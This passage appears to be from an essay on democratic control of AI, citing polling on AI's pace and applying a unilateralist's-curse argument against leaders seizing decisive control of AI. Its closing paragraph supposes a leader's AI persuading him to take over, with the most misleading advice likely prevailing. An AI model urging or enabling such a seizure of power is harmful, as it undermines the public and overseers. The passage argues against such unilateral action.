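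Who gets to vote would matter for AI. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think too slowly. The leading companies would probably vote differently. But Americans are a small minority of the people affected by the decision, and those not yet born can't vote.

Voting is also less reliable on moral questions than in the model. Majorities correct errors well when people make them independently, but a whole society can share a moral blind spot, as happened with slavery. An official who thinks she has noticed one should say so publicly and try to win the vote. She has much less reason to act alone, because some people who feel just as certain are wrong.

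The same reasoning applies to taking power to save the world. Suppose five leaders could each seize decisive control of AI, and each would do so only if he sincerely believed it would prevent extinction. If a takeover would do more harm than good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is much higher than the chance that any particular one is mistaken. Herd hopes that a good person's AI would persuade him to take over if refusing were worse. If several such people each listened to their own AI, the one who acted would probably be the one with the most misleading advice.
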